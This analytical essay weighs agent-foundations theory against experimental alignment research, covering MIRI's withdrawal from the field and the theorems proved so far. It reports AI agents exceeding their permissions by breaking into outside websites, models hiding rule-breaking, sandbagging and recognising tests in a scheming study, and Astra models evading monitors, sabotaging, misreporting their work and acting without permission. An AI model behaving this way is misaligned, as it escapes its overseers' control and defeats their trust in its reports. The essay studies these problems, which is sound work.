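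The most likely design now looks much more likely than it did in 2016. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plans on the assumption that the current paradigm will continue. It focuses on foundation models, large networks trained on broad data by gradient descent, which changes a network in many small steps to reduce its errors. It considers it plausible that such methods will produce powerful AI by 2030. If $p$ is 0.8, knowing the design for certain would make researchers only 25% more productive, so they have little reason to wait for certainty or to insist on results that hold for every conceivable design.

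Some researchers at MIRI thought that nobody could align prosaic AGI, and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that an argument for impossibility has to rule out every approach anyone might think of, and that no existing argument came close. He added that if alignment were impossible, it would be extremely important to establish this, since developers would then have to coordinate to avoid building such systems. Altair similarly says that disproving his theorem would be as exciting as proving it. We would learn something if either programme failed, so this isn't a reason to prefer one of them.

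In 2016 Christiano thought the existing alignment proposals were so far from working code that researchers would need good ideas before they knew which experiments to run, so his argument was not originally one for experiments. A proof about networks trained by gradient descent would count as prosaic work. His argument is an objection to theorems that ignore how people will build AI, and it isn't clear that selection theorems ignore this. Victoria Krakovna, a core contributor to DeepMind's 2025 paper, praised them because they apply to systems built with machine learning.

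Rohin Shah, its lead author, in 2021 rated Wentworth's programme above other alignment research he had seen proposed, but preferred to study particular paths to AGI. His earlier criticism of coherence arguments helps to explain the preference. According to those arguments, an agent makes a mistake if it pays for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with. But an agent that enjoys trading has made no mistake. To conclude anything about an agent's behaviour, one must add an assumption, for example that it wants money only for what it buys. Whether a given AI satisfies that assumption depends on how its developers trained it, so someone has to study the training.

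Shah and colleagues also think a leading developer's main safety effort should go to methods that fit into current AI development. They consider agent foundations worth investing in too, as a longer-term bet. They therefore disagree with the theorists about how many people should do each kind of work, but their position leaves room for some to attempt the theorem.

### Finding out that one is wrong

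Experiments can expose a mistaken assumption in weeks, whereas a theorist may reason correctly for years from a definition that turns out not to fit anything of interest.

Charlie Steiner gave an example in the 2021 discussion with Wentworth. Leonard Savage's classic derivation of expected utility treats an action as a function from states of the world to consequences. It requires that for any two available actions $f$ and $g$, and any set of states $E$, the mixed action

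$$h(s) = \begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } s \in E \\ g(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

is available too. Someone deciding between a job in Lima and a job in Oslo would therefore also have to rank the option of taking the Lima job if it rains in Cairo next Tuesday and the Oslo job if it doesn't. Steiner objected that humans don't work that way, and that a model of them should include the psychological limits on which actions they consider. Nobody could discover this by checking Savage's proof, because the proof is valid. One has to look at people.

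The agent-structure programme runs the same risk. Altair left his measure of agent structure undefined. A team could pick a definition and spend four years trying to prove that capable policies must score highly. If the definition gives a low score to Flint's program, which models and plans without separate parts for each, the team will fail to prove the theorem or have to exclude a system that may be just as dangerous. If it gives the program a high score, the theorem may be true but of no help to an inspector looking for separate parts.

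Theorists do get some quick feedback from thought experiments. Thane Ruthenis found a condition missing from Wentworth's statement of the problem almost as soon as it appeared, by imagining a thermostat under attack. But thought experiments can expose only the mistakes that somebody thinks of, whereas a trained network may behave in a way that nobody imagined.

The experimental strategy also relies on an assumption, which Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, that general capabilities will not jump suddenly when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. (Progress may still be very fast in calendar time, because AI systems could do more of the research.) If that holds, researchers can test their methods on each generation of models and notice when a method stops working. For example, a safety technique that depends on models being unable to plan a week ahead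 should start to fail on models that can barely plan that far, which are less dangerous than later ones.

Watching for problems and then fixing them works only for mistakes that people can observe and survive. Shah and colleagues say that developers can't rely on this approach when the harm could be severe enough to damage humanity. They cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis, because no small experiment could have tested it safely. This is a good precedent for having a theory, but those scientists could base their calculations on existing nuclear physics. Researchers in agent foundations would have to develop the underlying theory as well as apply it.

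Researchers who work with present AI systems can learn of their errors faster than theorists usually do. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents, working on a cybersecurity test, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, the Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive techniques to get into their websites. OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system, which flagged another agent within 15 minutes when it slipped through a gap in its internet restrictions in September. However, some of the earlier errors were discovered because outsiders found the agents in their own systems, and a sufficiently capable agent might leave no one able to report what it had done.

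### Methods that developers can use

Experimental work also yields techniques that a company can use in its next model. Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, consisting of methods that developers could apply to their present training process at short notice. One method is to have two copies of a model criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge, so that the judge learns of flaws she would have missed. Another is to treat the model like a possibly disloyal employee, limiting its access and using other models to monitor it. Developers can use both methods without knowing whether the model contains a search process.

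Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, carried out one of the most thorough studies of such a technique with OpenAI in September 2025. The study tested whether training could make models less inclined to scheme. The researchers could not measure scheming directly, because a good schemer hides its goals, so they measured covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule, withholding relevant information, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

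The training used a method called deliberative alignment. The researchers wrote a short set of principles prohibiting covert actions and strategic deception. They trained the models on examples in which a model reasoned about how the principles applied before acting, and then used reinforcement learning to strengthen this behavior. To check whether the training generalized, they tested the models in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations, that differed substantially from the training examples.

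| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Both rates fell by a factor of about 30. That is a large effect in unfamiliar situations, and it came from a technique OpenAI already knew how to use. Developers have gained nothing close to this from results about agent structure. Some covert actions remained after the training, including a few serious ones.

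However, the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be taking a test. When the researchers varied how aware the models were of being tested, the models acted covertly less often when they believed they were in a test than when they didn't. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from better recognition of tests.

A little arithmetic shows how misleading the rates could be in the worst case. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the model thinks someone is testing it, and let $c_{\text{test}}$ and $c_{\text{real}}$ be its rates of covert action when it does and doesn't think so. The rate that researchers observe is

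$$c_{\text{observed}} = a\,c_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,c_{\text{real}}.$$

Suppose a model never acts covertly when it suspects a test and does so 13% of the time otherwise. If training changed only how often it suspected a test, from 0% to 97% of runs, the observed rate of covert action would drop from 13% to 0.39%, even though its behaviour when it didn't suspect a test had not changed. Nothing in the study suggests that anything so extreme happened, but the rates in the table can't rule it out. Only the further experiments on awareness provide evidence on this, and they relied on models that wrote down their suspicions in plain English.

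Later models have made it riskier to rely on reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But Astra also had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, and it notes that these results came mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. It nevertheless concluded that developers need ways to audit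 alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

In the system card published with the model, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what alignment tests can show about its behaviour elsewhere. One critical review, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, argues that counts of flags on mundane tasks can't support broad claims that a model is well aligned. That goes too far for anyone choosing between two models for tomorrow's coding work, since half as many serious flags is a good reason to choose Astra, though a much weaker reason to trust it with a kind of task no one has tested it on.

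### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

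Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, where the model gives up at the first obstacle. Mint notes that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A model that asks permission at every step is safe but not very useful, while one that never gives up will eventually get around an obstacle that someone put there on purpose. It's hard to see how to find the right balance without training and testing models.

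People who favour experiments can count the episode as a success. Researchers measured a problem before the public had the model, and the company cancelled a launch the day before its annual developer conference. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That was 50 days after confirming it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent-structure theorem would not have helped with the decision, at least in the forms that Kwa and Altair propose. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra presumably model the world and plan to about the same degree. They differ in how honestly they report their work and how readily they exceed their instructions, and a score for agent structure would not measure either difference.

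Theorists can point to the regression itself. OpenAI had just reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and the next version got worse at this. The company had not learned enough about producing well-behaved models to predict how a slightly more capable one would behave. The tests caught the problem only because the model misbehaved where testers were looking.

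The replacement gives them a better argument. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which sounds similar to the dishonesty that contributed to GPT-6.1's failure. It showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes an unchanged score to mean a worse model and concludes that OpenAI is losing ground.

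Mowshowitz's account is hard to refute, but that is partly a weakness, because almost any set of scores would fit it. He attributes the model's good alignment scores partly to its awareness of being tested, and he suspects that the same awareness led it to hold back on some tests of biological knowledge, where it scored poorly. But if models do recognise tests, the problem is with the tests, and he is right that their results are then less informative.

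Passing an alignment test is weaker evidence that a model is sound if a flawed model would often pass too. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw, and a sound model passes the tests 95% of the time. If a flawed model passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises your confidence that the model is sound to 83%. If the flawed model recognises most of the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises your confidence only to 51%. Recognising tests doesn't weaken the evidence from a failure in the same way, because a model usually has little to gain by pretending to behave worse than it does. OpenAI therefore had good reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but has weaker reason to trust GPT-6.2.

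### From tested models to superintelligence

Theorists worry most about systems far more capable than any yet tested. In a research agenda written at MIRI, Taylor (2016) argued that methods for aligning such systems must still apply when the systems are much more capable than today's, and that methods are unsatisfactory in the long term if they depend on a system not knowing something it could discover. Most behavioural tests fail this standard because they work best when the model doesn't know it is being tested, and a capable model can often find out.

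Even a model with a perfect test record could fail often in use. If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of tasks, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tasks in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so a model that passed all 54,000 tasks in a simulation like OpenAI's could still fail one task in 18,000, or about 55 a day at a million tasks a day. The calculation also assumes that real tasks resemble the test tasks. If a superintelligent system could overpower its developers, they could not safely reproduce that situation in a test, because a faithful reproduction would give the system the same opportunity.

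Christiano would answer that nobody has to test a superintelligence today. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI wants a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano wants to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when they built it. That generation could then work on aligning its successors, and so on. Christiano also expects several "saving throws", or chances for something to go right after something else has gone wrong. On this view, the results of present experiments have to carry over only to models somewhat more capable than those tested.

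But errors may accumulate. If each generation independently has a 99% chance of aligning the next, the chance that 50 successive handovers all go well is about 61%. That figure is probably too low if later systems can repair earlier mistakes, and too high if one hidden flaw passes down the whole line. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has objected that training a system for some behaviour produces something that mostly shows the behaviour but also has many strange quirks. He accused Christiano of reasoning as if training for a result simply produced that result. Each generation can correct quirks that are small and visible, but repeating the process doesn't help with quirks that the generation doing the checking can't see.

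In DeepMind's paper, Shah and colleagues plan for systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. They want to prepare for the capabilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale. They can postpone later risks because they assume approximate continuity, which would give them evidence from intermediate systems before they have to deal with anything much more powerful. They expect that they would have missed a major problem if this assumption failed, for example if a single jump led from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete.

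They also distinguish several ways to argue that a particular system is safe. A developer can show that the system is too weak to cause severe harm even if it tries, but that argument may soon stop working. Or they can show that monitors would catch any harmful action in time, provided the monitors are not misaligned and covering for the system. A developer can also argue that training rewarded the right behaviour, but must then show that it covered the situations the system will meet after release. All of these arguments get harder to defend as systems become more capable.

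The remaining way is to understand the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, without trying every input. Such an argument would hold even if the model recognised every test, because the evidence would come from its internals rather than its behaviour. An agent-structure theorem might help here. Shah and colleagues judge that interpretability is still far from mature enough to support an argument of this kind.

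## The view that the theory cannot be finished in time: MIRI's withdrawal and the team's return

If tests can't show that a superintelligent system is safe, people will need other grounds for trusting it, and a theory of agents might supply them. But the theory helps only if researchers finish it before someone builds such a system. Some people who think alignment needs this kind of theory have concluded that it will come too late, and they put slowing AI development ahead of technical work. MIRI's leaders take this view, although MIRI was for years the main organization working on agent foundations.

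### From agent foundations to policy

According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013, then in 2017 moved its main effort to new alignment projects that involved much more engineering, though some of its researchers continued working on the theory.

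MIRI gave up on the engineering projects first. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research and spent the next two years looking for a better plan. It kept the agent foundations team at the same size during those years.

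In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, as did the reaction of policymakers and the public to warnings about extinction. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum on AI that Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday. That autumn, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, and one researcher answered 52.

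MIRI concluded that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If they wouldn't agree yet, they could at least build an "off switch", the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI thought such efforts "very unlikely to save us", but still more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of. Stewart (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, reported less hope of solving alignment in time and relatively more hope of an agreement between governments.

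In its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), dated 14 June, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues on the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it inside the institute. MIRI explained that, as AI advanced, both men had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funds, but decided against both.

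In a financial update later that year, MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, so it was not short of money. It also wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and in the larger field.

Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote on 8 August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The decision process, and then looking for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He hadn't found funding and had set up a page where readers could support him directly. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had advised him to keep doing roughly what he had been doing, and he mainly expected to follow that advice. This is compatible with MIRI's decision, because a line of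 research can be too slow for an institute to rely on and still be the most useful thing a particular person can do.

### Buying time and using it

A simple model shows why people who expect little time turn to delay. Suppose that theorists working at their present pace would need $M$ years on average to finish a useful theory, and that in each year they have the same chance of finishing it if they haven't already. If superintelligence is $T$ years away and governments delay it by another $D$ years, the chance that the theory comes first is

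$$P = 1 - e^{-(T+D)/M}.$$

Neither MIRI's strategy update nor its newsletter contains an estimate of $M$. With 30 years as an illustration, the chances are as follows.

| | 9 years left | 3 years left |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 26% | 10% |
| Theorists work twice as fast | 45% | 18% |
| Governments delay AI by ten years | 47% | 35% |

In this model, a delay as long as the time left does as much good as doubling the pace of research. A ten-year delay is therefore almost as valuable as a doubling when nine years are left, but much more valuable when three are left. The model also overstates the chance of finishing a theory when little time is left. If a theory needs several results, each of which depends on the one before, it will hardly ever be finished in the first three years.

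But nobody can choose a ten-year delay. With nine years left, making such a delay one percentage point more likely raises the chance of success by 0.21 percentage points, while making theorists 1% faster raises it by 0.22. With three years left, the figures are 0.26 and 0.09. A mathematician in a small field might find it easier to speed up the field by 1% than to make an international treaty one percentage point more likely. So someone can agree with MIRI that the world should slow AI down first and still do more good by proving theorems.

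A delay also achieves nothing in this model if nobody works on the theory. One reader of the June newsletter objected that delaying superintelligence by a year has little point if nobody does useful alignment research in that year, and argued that the goal should be to maximise the product of the delay and the rate of new insights. Another asked why MIRI wouldn't at least host research on problems it thinks someone must eventually solve.

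A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee personally considered the work's existence net positive. The leaders' loss of hope explains why MIRI stopped paying for the team, but not quite why it also declined to host the team with separate funding, which would have cost it much less. One of the team's supporters had drafted an open letter against the decision, but came to think that the split might be healthier because the researchers could raise their own money, set their own agenda, and no longer depend on an organisation that had lost hope in their work.

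Soares and Yudkowsky have another reason for not supporting such work, which would apply even if there were a long pause. In a footnote to its strategy update, MIRI reports that both think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading minds to computers, and then let smarter people work out alignment. One reader of the newsletter replied that those smarter people would presumably benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

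A reader of the strategy update argued that the field of mind uploading should grow now, so that trained researchers would be ready when a pause came. The same reasoning supports starting work on agent foundations before a pause, because learning the existing theory takes years. As the reader noted, the argument depends on the pause being short or fragile, because in an indefinite pause people could build the field from nothing.

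Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented from the new strategy in another footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to do more technical work to support regulation, for example on safety standards, including experiments and theoretical frameworks that drew on its experience with agent foundations. She expected more from persuading scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years. Theoretical work would then help bring about a slowdown instead of depending on one. An agent-structure theorem could conceivably contribute if regulators could use it to identify which kinds of system must contain a planner and therefore need inspection. But such a theorem is still far from finished, and Thiergart's plan would require it sooner, in time to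 influence regulators.

### How far the verdict extends

MIRI's team did not mainly work on agent-structure theorems. Demski describes his main research programme as tiling agents, the study of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as those that make it safe. More broadly, he asks when one intelligence can trust another. This is hard because the other may be at least as intelligent as you. If you hire a chess player much better than yourself to finish your game, you can't predict their moves, so you have to trust them on general grounds, such as knowing that they want you to win. An AI that builds a smarter successor has the same problem, and so do the people who build the AI.

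A tiling result starts with a description of an agent and derives what the agent will preserve when it changes itself, whereas an agent-structure theorem would derive a description of a system's internal structure from its behaviour. Progress on one may not help much with the other. Even with a complete theory of tiling, an inspector would still need another way to determine whether a trained network contains an agent to which the theory applies.

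The rest of the tradition is similar. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen lists the earlier work that he and his colleagues want to build on, including logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, and Cartesian frames, a formalism for dividing the world into an agent and its environment. The item closest to agent structure is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which analyses when training might produce a system that itself searches for plans but does not prove that capable systems must be like that. Garrabrant was at MIRI when he asked his 2019 question about agent-like architecture, but the question was not itself a result.

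*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, a discussion among several researchers, defines the field more broadly than "old-school MIRI-type Agent Foundations". Selection theorems and Altair's proposed theorem belong to this broader field. Soares and Yudkowsky ended their support because they thought there was too little time, and that reason still applies to this work to some extent. Any theory that needs decades will come too late if superintelligence is a few years away. But applying this argument to agent-structure theorems requires an estimate of how long they would take, which MIRI's announcement doesn't give. Researchers have already proved some partial results, such as the 2026 derivation of world models from low average regret, and an inspector might be able to use a few such results without a complete theory of agents.

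MIRI's record should also lower anyone's estimate of how fast a small team can settle basic questions about agency. Able people worked on agent foundations there for eleven years, and the two leaders who had sponsored them did not expect significant results soon enough. But other groups might move faster. Some of MIRI's research was secret, and Demski thinks the secrecy slowed it significantly by removing the feedback that public work gets, though he notes that some people at MIRI disagreed. Altair and Wentworth publish their problem statements, so they get that feedback.

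MIRI's withdrawal also gives little reason to prefer experiments on present AI systems to theorems. The institute gave up on its own engineering-heavy projects more than three years before it let the theorists go. In its January 2024 update, MIRI wrote that most of the alignment field was working on topics "orthogonal to the core difficulties" or assuming those difficulties away. Its leaders were pessimistic about almost every technical programme, so their pessimism about one is a poor guide to which is best. Their views do give someone choosing between theorems and experiments a reason to consider policy work.

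### Theory groups after 2024

After the team left MIRI, supporters set up a network for the field called AFFINE. It applied for a grant on behalf of several former members but received a relatively small amount, and for a while it seemed the members would have to apply for money separately. AFFINE has since turned to training people, and in 2026 it ran a month-long seminar on alignment theory for thirty participants, with Demski among the mentors.

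The organisers told participants not to work on anything empirical, or on anything they could make significant progress on in a month. They think that researchers get funding and status for quick, legible results, and that this pushes newcomers with a talent for foundational work toward easier but less important problems. Participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it. That rating measures enthusiasm rather than progress on alignment, and AFFINE admits that it can't measure whether it achieved its main aim of freeing people to think without worrying about output.

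The organisers responded to the shortage of time with a month without output because they expect AI systems to become good at well-specified problems sooner than at finding the right questions, and they want to train people to find those questions. Some participants worked, or wanted to work, in governance or public communication to give researchers more time. The organisers first saw this as a flaw in a seminar on theory. They changed their minds after those participants reported that the seminar had been more useful to them than events about governance, and they now plan to include such people deliberately. At AFFINE, at least, theory and efforts to slow AI have competed for people less directly than MIRI's history might suggest.

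In a funding proposal, AFFINE names Mateusz Bagiński as its creator and lists two members of Orthogonal, another agent foundations group, as part of its core team. When Orthogonal announced its founding, it expected significant progress on alignment within "months to years". Someone who shared MIRI's concern about short timelines could therefore still start a theory organisation if they believed their research agenda was fast enough.

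Other theory groups have mostly grown. In 2026 researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, founded Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theory with experiments. Its founders say in their launch post that two other theory groups, ARC and Simplex, are also expanding. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields, aims to turn vague safety goals into precise definitions and then invent mechanisms that provably meet them. MIRI looks like an exception, though a new group that wants staff is more likely to announce its founding than a small group is to announce that it has given up. Growth also shows only that funders and researchers think the work is worth trying. Most of these groups study learning, oversight or security, so their expansion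 is little evidence about the prospects of agent-structure theorems.

Resolution's founders start from much the same premise as MIRI. They think superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, and that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready. But they have not given up on theory. They are pursuing several lines of research at once, any of which could fail, and they hope AI systems can speed up the work. They also think some ideas from agendas with distant goals, including agent foundations, could improve methods for present language models before those agendas are complete. If this is right, it is too pessimistic to assume that a theory is useful only once it is finished, because part of it would have some value by itself.

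The founders add that they might find theoretical or empirical obstacles showing that alignment is difficult, instead of solutions. They stayed independent of the AI companies partly so that they could speak out about such obstacles. These findings would support the case for slowing down, much as Thiergart hoped theory might. According to *Open Thread 445*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Resolution had nearly 30 staff and $160 million within a couple of months.

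### The new team at Resolution

Around September 2026, Gillen announced that Resolution would have an agent foundations team made up of Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. The team intends to continue in the spirit of MIRI's team by creating new theory for understanding minds. It plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

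Gillen argues that engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they haven't seen and design for them. A bridge designer, for instance, can work out whether the bridge will survive a stronger storm than any on record. AI developers can't do this for a superintelligent system that has learned a great deal, modified itself and interacted with other agents. He hopes agent foundations will let people ask more precise questions about such a system. He also wants curiosity to motivate the team, because he thinks researchers without it easily drift away from the deep confusions that need to be resolved.

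The team is working on an account of concepts, on trust and legitimacy, and on better foundations for game theory. The project on trust and legitimacy continues Demski's work on when one intelligence can trust another. None of these projects is an attempt to prove an agent-structure theorem, although an account of concepts might help define what counts as a world model.

Gillen and his colleagues joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI can speed up their research, though he isn't sure it will help much. He had worried that Resolution's work on automation might also improve AI capabilities and so leave less time. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid this, but he doesn't want anyone to read the team's arrival as an endorsement of everything else the organisation does.

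Gillen largely agrees with the institute that let the earlier team go about priorities. He thinks work to delay or stop the race toward superintelligence is generally more important than technical safety research. He still sees value in "continuing to chip away at the knowledge needed for alignment", and his team will do that. But he thinks its work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon.

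## Whether such theorems can be proved

How long a theory of agent structure would take to develop depends on how hard its theorems are to prove, and the best evidence of that is what people have already proved. Since the 1940s, mathematicians have proved several theorems that seem to be about agents' internal structure, but the older ones concern only behaviour. Results published since 2024 do more to establish internal structure, at least for world models.

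### Coherence and regulation

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known coherence theorem in 1947. It concerns someone who chooses among lotteries, which offer various outcomes with known probabilities. They assume that she can compare any two lotteries and that her preferences never run in a circle. They also assume that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, and that mixing the same further lottery into both sides of a comparison never changes her preference. It follows that some function $u$ gives each outcome $x_i$ a number, such that she prefers a lottery with probabilities $p_i$ to one with probabilities $q_i$ exactly when

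$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) > \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i).$$

Savage's 1954 theorem derives the probabilities from preferences among actions instead of taking them as known, so it assigns the person beliefs as well as utilities.

These assumptions are all conditions on a list of preferences, so the conclusions can only describe that list. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that picks every action at random, which requires no beliefs. The paper adds that beliefs assigned this way give no evidence about whether the agent has learned how its environment works.

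The Good Regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, sounds more promising, because its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator responds to a system, and the system's state and the response together produce an outcome. A good regulator keeps the outcome's entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, as low as possible. As Richens and colleagues restate the result, under several strong assumptions such a regulator responds deterministically to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this rule for responding a model.

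Suppose the state $S$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is 0 when the response $R$ matches $S$ and 1 when it doesn't. A regulator that copies the state holds the outcome at 0, and one could reasonably say it carries information about the system. Now change the outcome to the product $S \times R$. A regulator that always responds with 0 also holds the outcome at 0, and it is also a model by Conant and Ashby's definition, even though it uses no information about the system.

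Wentworth repaired the theorem in 2021. In his version, the regulator receives some data about the system, stores a summary in memory, and only later receives the task it must perform. If the possible tasks are varied enough and the memory holds no more than the regulator needs, the memory must amount to a probability distribution over the system's states given the data. This conclusion does concern the regulator's internal structure. But Wentworth assumes that the regulator has a separate memory through which all its information about the system must pass, and an agent-structure theorem is supposed to derive the existence of separate parts.

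### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues asked whether an agent can become good at many long tasks without learning how its environment works. Their environment has finitely many states. At each step the agent sees the current state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent can reach any state from any other, and it has at least two actions. They define a world model as an estimate of every $P_{ss'}(a)$ with a known limit on its error.

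In the simplest goals, the agent must bring about some combination of state and action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these subgoals in a fixed order, and its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals. A goal may also offer alternatives, and its depth is then that of the longest one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in ten steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. This goal has depth 10.

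The agent takes a goal as input and acts on it deterministically. It needn't be perfect. For every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$, it must satisfy

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi'),$$

where $P(\psi \mid \pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ achieves the goal. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 54% of the time. Nothing else about the agent matters, including how anyone trained it and whether its preferences are coherent.

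The proof gives the agent goals that force it to bet. Say we want to know how often pressing a certain button in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can start with one action, then press the button $N$ times in state $s$ and land in $s'$ at most $k$ times. Or it can start with a different action, then press the button $N$ times and land there more than $k$ times. The first action commits the agent to one option, so it shows which outcome the agent treats as the better bet. We repeat this with larger and larger $k$ and note where the agent switches from one option to the other.

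With ten presses and a true probability of 0.2, the number of landings is more than one 62% of the time, so a perfect agent bets on "more than one". It is at most two 68% of the time, so the agent bets on "at most two". The agent therefore switches at $k = 2$, and two out of ten gives an estimate of 0.2. (The published algorithm first subtracts one half from the switching point, which here gives 0.15.)

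An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much. If $X$ is the number of landings and the agent bets on "at most $k$", the regret condition requires

$$P(X \le k) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(X > k), \quad\text{so}\quad P(X \le k) \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2-\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ the right-hand side is 47%, so the agent can afford the worse bet only when the two are nearly even. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from an average, then keeps the switching point within $\sqrt{NP(1-P)/(1-\delta)}$ of $NP$. Each press adds two subgoals and the opening action adds one, so the depth is $n = 2N+1$. Dividing by $N$ gives the theorem's bound on the error,

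$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a true probability of 0.2 and $\delta = 0.1$, the policy of an agent that can handle goals of depth 21 must determine the probability to within 0.133. At depth 201, the error is at most 0.042. Greater depth can also make up for lower competence. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, but at depth 201 its policy still determines the probability to within 0.126.

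However, the model can leave out rare events. If the true probability is one in a thousand, the bound at depth 201 with $\delta = 0.1$ is 0.0033, more than three times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the condition while treating such an event as impossible, which is a serious gap if the event is an accident.

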